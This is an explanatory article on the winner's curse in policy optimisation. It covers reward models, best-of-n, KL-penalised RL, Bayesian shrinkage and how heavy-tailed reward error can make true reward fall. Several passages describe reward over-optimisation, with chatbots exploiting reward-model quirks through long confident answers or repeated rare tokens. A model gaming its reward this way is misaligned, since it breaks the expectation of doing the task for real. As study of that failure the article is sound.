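# Reward over-estimation and the winner's curse in policy optimisation

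## Policies, reward estimates and the winner's curse: the background

In policy optimisation, the winner's curse means that the option with the highest score on an imperfect measure tends to be worth less than its score. For example, a language model might write a hundred answers to one question, and a scoring program might grade each out of ten. Suppose every answer deserves a 6, and the program's grades are typically off by about a point in either direction, with the errors cancelling out over the hundred answers. The system keeps the answer with the highest grade, which might be 8.4, although that answer also deserves only a 6. Real answers differ in quality, so the highest grade usually reflects both a better answer and a scoring error in its favour.

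A *policy* is the rule or model that assigns probabilities to actions or, for a language model, to responses. The *true reward*, r, is the quantity the designer wants to maximise. Designers can rarely compute it, so they instead optimise a *reward estimate*, r̂, such as the output of a trained network or an automatic checker, or an average over a finite sample. The *error* on a response is r̂ − r. *Overestimation* is a positive average error on the responses the policy selects, regardless of the average error over all candidates. In the example above, the average error over the hundred answers is zero, but the error on the selected answer is 2.4.

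### Training a reward model and optimising against it

For chatbots the estimate usually comes from a *reward model*, a network that developers train on human comparisons. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B:

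P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r̂(A) − r̂(B)]))

Under this formula, a response has a 50 percent chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, 73 percent when it leads by one point and 88 percent when it leads by two. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A reward model's error is therefore defined only once r̂ and r are on a common scale, for instance after shifting each to average zero over the same set of responses.

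Errors can enter reward estimates at several points. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions networks that cannot fit the preferences and networks that overfit the comparisons they were trained on. An earlier source of error is the gap between what labellers prefer in a controlled setting and what users want from the finished product. According to Lambert, even a reward model with almost no training error gives scores that are at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs in use.

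Developers commonly use such a score in two ways. One is *best-of-n*, which optimises the output without changing the language model. It draws n responses from the *reference policy*, the policy before optimisation, and keeps the one with the highest r̂. Sampling and selection together form a policy, since they make some responses more likely than they were under the reference policy, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

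Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable, round after round. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that the training objective becomes

average r̂ − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the new policy, π_ref the reference policy and β a number that sets the price of moving. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. If every response the new policy gives is twenty times as likely as it was before, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically travels much further by this measure than best-of-n does.

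Both procedures depend only on r̂, so a point of over-estimation raises a response's chances exactly as much as a point of true reward.

Outside language models, the estimate is often a *value function*, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect if it starts in a given situation and follows a given policy, usually with later rewards discounted. An action-value function, written Q, gives that total for each action the agent might take first. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated Q selects on an imperfect estimate, much as best-of-n does.

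### Oil leases, and the names of the effect

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining won nearly every tract it had bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and paying for them strained its budget for a couple of years. The company then lowered its bids so far that it bought nothing. Ed Capen, a geophysicist there, recalled in AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that the research department had cut the bids by about 30 percent while the geologists and geophysicists, unaware of this, marked down their own figures. His colleagues then simulated the bidding with 20,000 trials, and Atlantic settled on bids of around 30 percent of its own value estimate, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

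Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell published the reasoning in 1971, in the article that the magazine credits with the first use of "winner's curse". When several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the one with the highest estimate will tend to bid the most. So even if the estimates are right on average, a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical treatment, supported the hypothesis and found that it held well beyond the case the three had described.

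Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, illustrates how far the estimates could differ with the 1969 Alaska North Slope sale, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. It is less clear whether the companies lost money. One analysis that Thaler cites, of 1,223 Gulf leases, found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value. Another, with different assumptions about prices and discounting, found that the firms would have made a profit, although 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding lower. Many economists doubted that firms suffered from the winner's curse, because this would require them to repeat the same expensive mistake.

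The laboratory evidence is cleaner. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, describes an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson in which MBA students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8.00. The students underestimated the value on average, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, an overpayment of $2.01.

Thaler distinguishes two senses in which a winner can be "cursed". The winner may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or may make a profit but still find the tract worth less than the experts had estimated. Kagel would reserve the term for bidders who fail to allow for the effect, and he regrets that theorists also use it simply for the gap between the naive estimate and the expected value given a win. Work on policy optimisation mostly uses the term for this gap, regardless of how much harm it does.

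Policy optimisation differs from an auction in that one estimator values many objects, rather than many estimators valuing one. Decision analysts had been studying this arrangement under other names. J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote of "postdecision surprises" in 1984, and Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave the effect the name that decision analysts now use. They showed that someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because of the selection itself. A 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, traces the term to their paper and adds that an article on decision trees covered much of the same material a year later.

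In reinforcement learning the usual name is *maximisation bias*. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning action values, takes the highest of several estimated values as its estimate of the highest true one. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt showed that this produces a positive bias and linked it to the winner's curse in auctions and to earlier work on decision making. Writers on AI alignment have a fourth name, *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In this version of the law, the mildest, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting hard on the measure also selects for noise.

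### Inflated estimate, worse choice, falling true reward

People who invoke the winner's curse may mean any of three things. The first is that the estimate is inflated, so the selected policy's r̂ exceeds its r on average. The second is that optimisation picked a worse policy than another that was available. The third is that true reward falls as optimisation continues.

An example from a comment on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows the difference between an inflated estimate and a worse choice. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each has an estimate of its contents printed on the lid. The first lid reads 50, which is exact. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but for each estimate someone rolled two twenty-sided dice and added the difference between them to the true count. Those lids read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who picks the box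 marked 60 gets 15 coins fewer than estimated, and 5 fewer than if they had picked the box marked 50.

The 15 is how much the winning estimate is inflated, and the 5 is how much is lost by choosing a worse box. Without the exact box, the inflation is still 15, but the choice loses nothing because the remaining boxes all hold the same amount. More generally, if the candidates look alike beforehand and their estimates have equal, well-behaved noise (such as a bell curve), the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, however inflated that estimate is. Another commenter on the post made roughly this point, saying that correcting for the curse usually leaves the ranking unchanged, but changes it when a high estimate is also unreliable.

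Correcting a policy's estimated reward does not necessarily lead to a better choice of policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this criticism of a family of statistical corrections for the optimistic bias. These corrections give a less biased estimate for the policy that optimisation produced, but they do not help find a better one if that policy is ineffective.

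To say that true reward falls is to compare policies in a sequence, each more heavily optimised than the last. As n grows, or as training moves the policy further from its starting point, r̂ rises, while r may keep rising more slowly, level off or fall. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which r̂ is still rising but r has stalled or begun to fall. Even a policy that has an inflated score and is a worse choice than some rival can be better than every less optimised version of itself. Lambert presents the eventual fall in r as a recurring pattern in training on human feedback, and experimenters have measured it under particular conditions.

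An independent measurement of the selected policy's reward is enough to show that the original estimate was inflated. Showing that a better policy was available also requires the true reward of at least one alternative, and showing that true reward declines with further optimisation requires measuring it at several strengths of optimisation. Many reports of "reward hacking" or "Goodharting" include only the independent measurement of the selected policy.

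### How this differs from a badly specified reward

A reward can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a company wants satisfied callers but rewards its telephone agent for short calls. Measuring call length more precisely would not help, because short calls are the wrong target. The problem in the opening example is noise in the grades. Grading each answer many times and averaging would reduce that noise, and grading the winner once more would tend to expose a lucky score, because the same error is unlikely to recur.

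Lambert makes a related distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model improves at the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy "was never quite right". He illustrates over-optimisation with chatbots that learn to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and with chatbots that repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model's training gives those tokens high scores.

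The rare tokens do not fit neatly on either side of that line. Their high score is an accident of the data and the training, which makes it look like estimation error, but it does not average out, because the same network will give the same response the same wrong score every time. Reward models are full of errors of this sort, which share features with both the winner's curse and a badly specified reward. The error on each response is fixed, as with a mistaken target, but the average over ordinary responses may be close to zero, as with noise. Optimisation then moves the policy towards the responses with large positive errors.

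*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines this middle ground for policies learned from historical records, such as rules for targeting treatments to patients. Earlier analyses had traced the curse to random noise in the outcomes, and the paper adds two sources that have little to do with noise. The first is a model too simple for the process behind the data, which stays biased even with unlimited data. A flexible model avoids this bias but needs regularisation to keep it from fitting chance patterns in the sample. Regularisation is the second source, because it pulls the model's estimates towards zero wherever data are scarce. A harmful action that rarely appears in the records can then look nearly harmless. Either bias can be small across the historical data but large for the actions that a new policy favours.

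To see how much this could matter in practice, they built a synthetic version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment rule could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The common evaluation method fits a predictive model and uses that model's predictions to evaluate the new policy. On the synthetic data, it produced an estimated gain of about 60 percent, all of it spurious. Published estimates for real refugees, from the same kind of method, range from 22 to 75 percent. The method could therefore have produced estimates of that size whether or not the gains existed. This does not show that the published gains are false, and one of the teams behind them has since responded with estimates that do not rely on a predictive model.

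## Why the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high

An estimate is *unbiased* if its error would average zero over many repetitions. Smith and Winkler showed that the highest of several unbiased estimates is still too high on average. There is a short proof that requires no assumptions about the shape of the error distribution.

### The inequality

Write r_i for the true reward of option i and r̂_i for its estimate. Let m be the option with the highest true reward and k the option with the highest estimate. By definition r̂_k is at least as high as r̂_m every time, so it is also at least as high on average. The average of r̂_m is r_m, because the estimate is unbiased. Therefore

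E[max r̂_i] ≥ r_m = max E[r̂_i],

where E is the average over repetitions.

This upward bias follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average output of a convex function (one that bends only upwards) is at least its output for the average input. Taking a maximum is a convex operation, and Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007) make this argument in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*. Suppose two options are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four cases and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5.

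The inequality compares the winning estimate with the best true reward, but the winner may not be the best option. Its disappointment, r̂_k − r_k, splits into three parts:

r̂_k − r_k = (r̂_k − r̂_m) + (r̂_m − r_m) + (r_m − r_k).

The best option's estimation error, r̂_m − r_m, averages zero. The winner's estimate exceeds the best option's by a margin of r̂_k − r̂_m, which is never negative. Choosing the winner instead of the best option loses r_m − r_k in true reward, which is also never negative. Expected disappointment is therefore the average margin plus the average loss.

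The sum is positive whenever another option's estimate has some chance of exceeding the best option's, as it always does with independent normal noise. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, prove that any chance of picking the wrong option makes expected disappointment positive, whatever the distributions of the true values and the estimates. Expected disappointment is zero if the estimates always rank the best option first, or if there is only one option.

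The argument also applies to choices from a continuous range, such as the settings of a decision rule fitted to a sample. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to show that a rule chosen for its low average loss on a sample tends to have a higher average loss on new data, and relates this to overfitting in machine learning.

### Three options worth nothing

The standard example of the effect's size comes from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper, and Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces it in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and since the chosen option is worth 0, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. This scales with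 the noise, so a standard deviation of 10 points would give an expected disappointment of 8.5 points.

The figure is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives around 2 for thirty options. Each additional option adds less than the one before.

Options of equal value are the worst case for disappointment, because even perfect estimates would not distinguish them. Smith and Winkler therefore also spaced the true values evenly, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, and kept the noise at 1. The disappointment figures they first printed for this case were wrong because of an error in the simulation. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the error, and they published a *Correction to* the paper in 2007. The table gives some of the old and new values.

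| Separation Δ | Right option chosen | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Separation still reduces the effect, but much more slowly than the paper suggested. Even when the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73 percent of the time, the expected disappointment is more than half the standard deviation of the noise.

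The correction does not identify the error, but the simulation seems to have left out the loss from choosing a worse option. The old figures match the gap in Jensen's inequality. At a separation of 1.0, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 more than the best option is worth. But the chosen option is sometimes a worse one, so its true value averages only about 0.68, and subtracting that from 1.22 gives the corrected 0.54.

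If so, the difference between the two columns is the loss from mistaken choices. This loss is zero when the options are equally good, because no choice is a mistake. It peaks at about a third of a standard deviation for separations between 0.6 and 1.0, then shrinks as mistakes become rare. Disappointment is therefore greatest when the options are equally good.

### Errors that the options share

The errors so far have been independent, but in practice they often have a common source. In Smith and Winkler's example, several plans for developing one oil field all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

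In the example with estimates of +1 or −1, if both estimates had the same error, both would be +1 or both would be −1, with equal probability. The higher estimate would then average 0, and the average disappointment would fall from 0.5 to 0. If the errors were always opposite, one estimate would always be +1, and the average disappointment would rise to 1.

For partly shared errors, write each option's error as c + e_i, where c is the same for every option and e_i is particular to option i. Adding c to every estimate does not change which is highest, so only the e_i affect the selection. If the total error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between any two options' errors is ρ, then c accounts for ρ of the variance and e_i for the remaining 1 − ρ. The noise that matters for selection thus has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), and the three-option result becomes

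expected disappointment = 0.85 × √(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the disappointment to 0.60, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.27. The disappointment is proportional to the square root of the share of error variance that is not common to all the options. Even when nine-tenths of the variance is common, almost a third of the disappointment found with independent errors remains.

A shared error can also have a nonzero average. Suppose a reward model scores every response to a prompt half a point too high. Because the error raises all the scores equally, best-of-n still picks the same response, but the winner's score is half a point more inflated. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö call this half point systematic bias and the rest of the disappointment selection bias. With four equal options, noise of 1 and a shared bias of 0.5, the total disappointment is 1.53, of which selection accounts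 for 1.03. With ten options, selection accounts for about three-quarters of the total.

They also estimated the two shares for 5,610 highway contracts that California's Department of Transportation awarded between 2000 and 2014, mostly to the lowest bidder. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion. According to their model, systematic bias explains about 24 percent of the $2.77 billion overrun, and the selection of low bids explains the rest. This split depends on the assumption that the spread of the bids is a fair guide to the spread of the true costs, which nobody can check for contractors who lost.

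The same paper shows that an analyst could easily miss the selection effect. In a simulation of 100 decisions, systematic bias caused 44 percent of the disappointment. A standard regression on only the chosen options attributed all of it to systematic bias, while a method that also used the estimates for the rejected options attributed 49 percent. So someone who records only how the selected policies turned out may conclude that the estimator is biased for every policy, even if selection causes most of the over-estimation.

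### Shrinking the estimates

To correct this, Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about what options of that kind are usually worth. They call this "disciplined skepticism" in the abstract of *The optimizer's curse*.

Suppose that true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that each estimate adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true reward r, given the estimate r̂, is proportional to

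exp(−(r − μ)² / 2s²) × exp(−(r̂ − r)² / 2σ²).

The product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the combined exponent to zero gives

(r − μ) / s² = (r̂ − r) / σ²,

and solving for r gives the *posterior mean*, the average true reward given the estimate:

posterior mean = μ + [s² / (s² + σ²)] × (r̂ − μ).

The fraction in square brackets is the weight on the estimate. It is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the real differences between options, and close to 0 when the noise is much larger. The correction is called shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean.

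Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment, because the posterior mean already averages over all the true rewards that could have produced the estimates, for the top option as much as for any other. Suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds normal noise with standard deviation 1. Each posterior mean is then half the estimate. The highest estimate averages 1.20, and the chosen option's true value averages 0.60, the same as its posterior mean.

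Smith and Winkler explain why even unbiased estimates need correcting. The raw estimates are right on average for given true values, but at the time of the decision, the decision maker knows the estimates and not the true values. The correction is to use posterior means, which are right on average for given estimates.

When every option has the same prior and the same noise, the formula applies the same weight to each, so the ranking doesn't change. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulates a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50. The top programme's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. The weight here is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. After this correction, the evaluator was as likely to underestimate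 the top programme as to overestimate it.

Unequal noise can reverse the choice. Under a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, take an option with an estimate of 3 and noise of 2, and another with an estimate of 2 and noise of 0.5:

- 3 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.6
- 2 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6

The option with the lower estimate is the better bet by a wide margin.

titotal's simulation shows how much this can cost. Half of the 30 programmes now had errors of 200 instead of 50, although their true effects were no better or worse on average. The highest raw estimate belonged to one of the noisier programmes 93 percent of the time. Picking the best-looking programme from the more precisely measured half saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the best-looking one overall. Ranking all 30 by their shrunken estimates did better still.

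Differences in sample size alone can also make the noisiest option the most likely to rank highest. Evans, Rivest and Stark (2014) prove that among three or more samples of different sizes from the same normal distribution, the smallest is the most likely to have the highest mean. With only two samples, each is equally likely to have the higher mean. They connect this result with the observation that the schools with the highest average results are often the smallest.

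Correcting each type of option for its average bias does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with ten options whose estimates are 2 too high on average but otherwise accurate, and ten whose estimates are nearly unbiased but extremely noisy. The best option is usually among the first ten. Subtracting the average bias lowers the estimates of those ten by 2 and barely changes the noisy ones, so a noisy option is chosen even more often, and the average true value of the chosen option falls by about 0.40.

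### The objection that this is only a misreading

One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked whether the post was just saying not to treat unbiased estimates as posterior means. In the normal model this is a fair description. Unbiased estimates and posterior means coincide only when the prior is infinitely wide, and someone who ranked options by correct posterior means would avoid the curse. Another commenter replied that separate Bayesian estimates for each option would have the same problem if they left out information the options share. Both commenters then agreed that each estimate must use everything known.

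If we accept the objection, avoiding the curse depends on having the right prior. The proof that posterior means do not disappoint on average assumes that the true values are drawn from the decision maker's prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee fails if they are drawn from a different distribution. A very wide prior hardly shrinks the estimates, so almost all of the overestimation remains. The post adds that people's priors will generally be wider than the real distribution, because they reflect ignorance, so some overestimation will remain after the correction.

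In the three-option example, where the true values and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the uncorrected disappointment averages 0.60. Someone who assumed a standard deviation of 3 for the true values would shrink the estimates by only a tenth and still be disappointed by 0.48. Someone who assumed 0.5 would shrink them by four-fifths and find the chosen option worth 0.36 more than expected. Even the right prior does not remove the bias for every set of options. If all three were worth exactly 0, the winner's posterior mean would still be 0.42 too high on average.

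These mistakes can change the choice as well as the prediction when the options have unequal noise, but affect only the prediction when the noise is equal. In the comparison between the estimates of 3 and 2, the more precise option wins if the prior standard deviation is below about 2.7, and the noisier one wins if it is above that. Two analysts with the same data and the same view of the noise could therefore pick different options if they assumed different prior standard deviations.

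titotal lists the practical obstacles for charity evaluation. Evaluators never see the true effects, so they must separate the spread of the effects from the spread of the errors using estimates that mix the two. Programmes of a similar kind share sources of error, and a correction that ignores this will shrink too much. Shrinkage can also count the same doubt twice. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, already multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence rests on a single experiment, and titotal argues that a correction for the curse should not come on top of this.

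Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from, and suggests a method that doesn't need them. It ranks options by how far each estimate could be off before the option's value fell below an acceptable minimum. If the minimum is 1, the estimate of 3 with noise of 2 can be too high by one standard deviation, and the estimate of 2 with noise of 0.5 by two, so the second option is safer. The method still needs a scale for each error, and its ranking depends on the minimum chosen.

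### Learning the prior from the options

A *hierarchical model* treats the options' true values as draws from a common prior distribution, and estimates the mean and spread of that prior from the options themselves. The model shrinks the estimates heavily if they vary no more than their noise would explain, because the true values are then probably close together, and shrinks them less if they vary much more.

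We can test this on the boxes of gold coins from the previous section. The numbers on the nine noisy lids average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The difference between two twenty-sided dice has a variance of 66.5, so noise accounts for almost all of the variation, and real differences between the boxes account for only about 5. The weight on each lid is then 5 / 71.5, or 0.07. The estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the 50 coins in the exactly labelled box, which is the best one. But nine lids are too few to estimate a variance reliably, and if their numbers had varied somewhat more, the same calculation would have picked the box marked 60.

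In his 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman compares Smith and Winkler's hierarchical analysis with his own, written with Rogard and Lu. Smith and Winkler analyse a single choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while Rogard and colleagues analyse many choices between two options. In their example, a study tries two methods of teaching mathematics in each of several school districts, and each district then adopts the method that did better there. The average of the winning scores overstates the expected national result. Adding districts does not help, because the winning score in each district is too high on average.

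Their hierarchical model uses data from all the districts to estimate each one. If the estimated spread between districts is zero, it pools the data for each method across the whole country. If the spread is very large, it leaves each district's average unchanged.

Gelman says the curse is that the naive estimate of the decisions' value is too optimistic, not that the optimiser makes bad decisions. This fits the teaching example, where both methods have equally noisy scores, but it fits less well where the uncertainty varies between options, as in the case Smith and Winkler consider.

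*SAGE* (2026), for example, is a system that improves the prompts given to a language model. In each cycle it tests several candidate prompts and promotes the one with the largest measured gain. Chaining the gains of the promoted prompts gave a total of +29.4 percent, which *SAGE* describes as optimistically biased because the same measurement was used to pick each prompt and to estimate its gain. The correction estimates the common mean and spread of the true gains, then shrinks each promoted gain toward that mean according to the noise in its measurement. The noise was larger than the spread of the true gains, so the formula above gives a typical measurement a weight below one half.

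An alternative to shrinkage is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Rogard and colleagues consider a bootstrap version, which simulates new samples from the fitted model to estimate how far the winning estimate tends to overshoot. Subtracting this amount can make the estimate less biased but more variable. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for randomised experiments, warns that the extra variance makes it harder to tell whether the winner really beats the default. It finds that the best correction depends on how large the true effects are likely to be and on the experimenter's aim, such as an accurate value for the winner, a reliable interval around it or a good choice among the options.

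## How overestimation grows with optimisation, and why the tail of the error matters

The calculations so far involved a handful of options, but a policy optimiser may choose among thousands or millions of responses. It therefore matters how quickly overestimation grows and whether true reward keeps growing with it.

### The growth of best-of-n

If the reward estimates for the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the highest of n draws is on average about √(2 log n) above the mean, where log is the natural logarithm. This approximation is too high for practical values of n, but it shows how slowly the maximum grows with n.

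| n | Average highest score | √(2 log n) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 8.21 |

The last column comes from a formula that does not depend on the normal distribution. Give each response a rank u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower. If there are no ties, the rank of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rank of the best of n draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws,

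KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that this formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score, and that it is an upper bound under weaker conditions. With ten equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, although the formula grows without limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this levelling-off numerically for small sets of responses.

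### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average r̂ minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy for this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where y is a response and Z is the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the estimate:

r̂(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

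Putting this into the objective for any policy π gives

average r̂ − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every policy, and KL(π ‖ π*) is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the optimum if Z is finite.

A smaller β makes differences in score matter more. If one response scores a point higher than another, optimisation multiplies its probability relative to the other by 2.7 when β is 1, and by 55 when β is 0.25.

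### When true reward and error are both normal

Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses, true reward and error are independent and normal with mean 0. Their variances are s² and σ², so the estimate has variance s² + σ².

Multiplying a normal density with variance v by exp(x/β) moves its mean up by v/β and leaves its variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance v is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2v. Eliminating β gives

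rise in the estimate = √(2 × KL × (s² + σ²)).

The factor exp(r̂/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(error/β), so optimisation raises true reward by s²/β and the error by σ²/β. The rise in true reward is therefore a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the rise in the estimate, which is also the weight on the estimate in the shrinkage formula.

If both variances are 1 and the divergence is 8 nats, the estimate rises by √32, or about 5.66, and true reward rises by about 2.83. In the table, the divergence stays at 8 nats and the variance of true reward stays at 1, while the noise varies.

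| Error variance σ² | Rise in estimate | Rise in true reward | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

Noisier reward estimates make the apparent improvement from optimisation larger and the real improvement smaller. Someone who compares two reward models by how much training raises the scores each one assigns would therefore choose the noisier one.

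Mroueh proves that if the estimate's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, no policy can raise the estimate by more than √(2 × variance × KL). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof. For any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the rise to KL/t + t × variance/2, and minimising this over t gives the square-root formula. With n = 1,000 and a variance of 1, best-of-n raises the estimate by 3.24, close to the limit of 3.44 for any policy with the same divergence.

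In this model, quadrupling the divergence doubles both the gain in true reward and the overestimation. The gap between r̂ and r widens indefinitely, but true reward never falls.

A limited amount of preference data can make true reward level off. In Aouad and colleagues' model each response has an independent true reward, so a policy learns nothing about a response that no labeller has compared with another. With M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses relevant to any one prompt, true reward can rise by at most

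s × √(2 × min[KL, log(1 + 2pM)]).

If there are 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand is relevant, the second term is 6.4 nats, and this limit does not rise as the policy moves further from the reference policy. Rewards whose scale follows this square-root law closely fitted the results of experiments with language models. Real responses resemble one another, so a reward model can generalise beyond the responses in its data. The theoretical model accounts for this only through p, the fraction of responses that are relevant.

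Under the normal model, true reward does not fall. It can fall if the error has a heavy tail, if the error depends on true reward, or if optimisation takes the policy to responses for which the estimate is no longer reliable.

### Why a heavy tail can make true reward fall

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution is light-tailed. The Laplace distribution is also light-tailed, but only just, because its tails shrink exponentially. Student's t distribution is heavy-tailed because its tails follow a power law.

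Suppose half of the responses are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. A wrong response scores 10 only if its error is 10, and a right one only if its error is 9. The probability that a response scoring 10 is right therefore depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. The table gives this probability for three error distributions: a normal with standard deviation 1, a Laplace with scale 1 and a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom.

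| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal error, each extra point of error is much rarer than the one before, so a very high score is strong evidence of a right answer. With Laplace error, each extra point is rarer by the same factor, so past some point a higher score is no stronger evidence. With Student's t error, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is right. Here the chance of a right answer peaks at 76 percent, at a score of about 2.3, and then falls towards 50 percent.

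In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for best-of-n when true reward is bounded and independent of the error. As n grows, average true reward approaches its maximum if the error is normal, levels off below the maximum if the error is Laplace, and falls back to the reference policy's average if the error is heavy-tailed. They also prove that average true reward never declines as n grows if the error is normal or Laplace, whatever the distribution of true rewards.

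The simulations went up to n = 512. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, true reward peaked and then declined. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, though the theory predicts that it would eventually decline at larger n. Best-of-n depends mostly on the top 1/n of the scores, so a curve that rises up to n = 512 may still fall beyond it.

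### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can protect true reward when the error has a heavy tail. Their central result is that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

The construction moves a small probability, c/t, to outcomes above a high threshold t. This raises the mean by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

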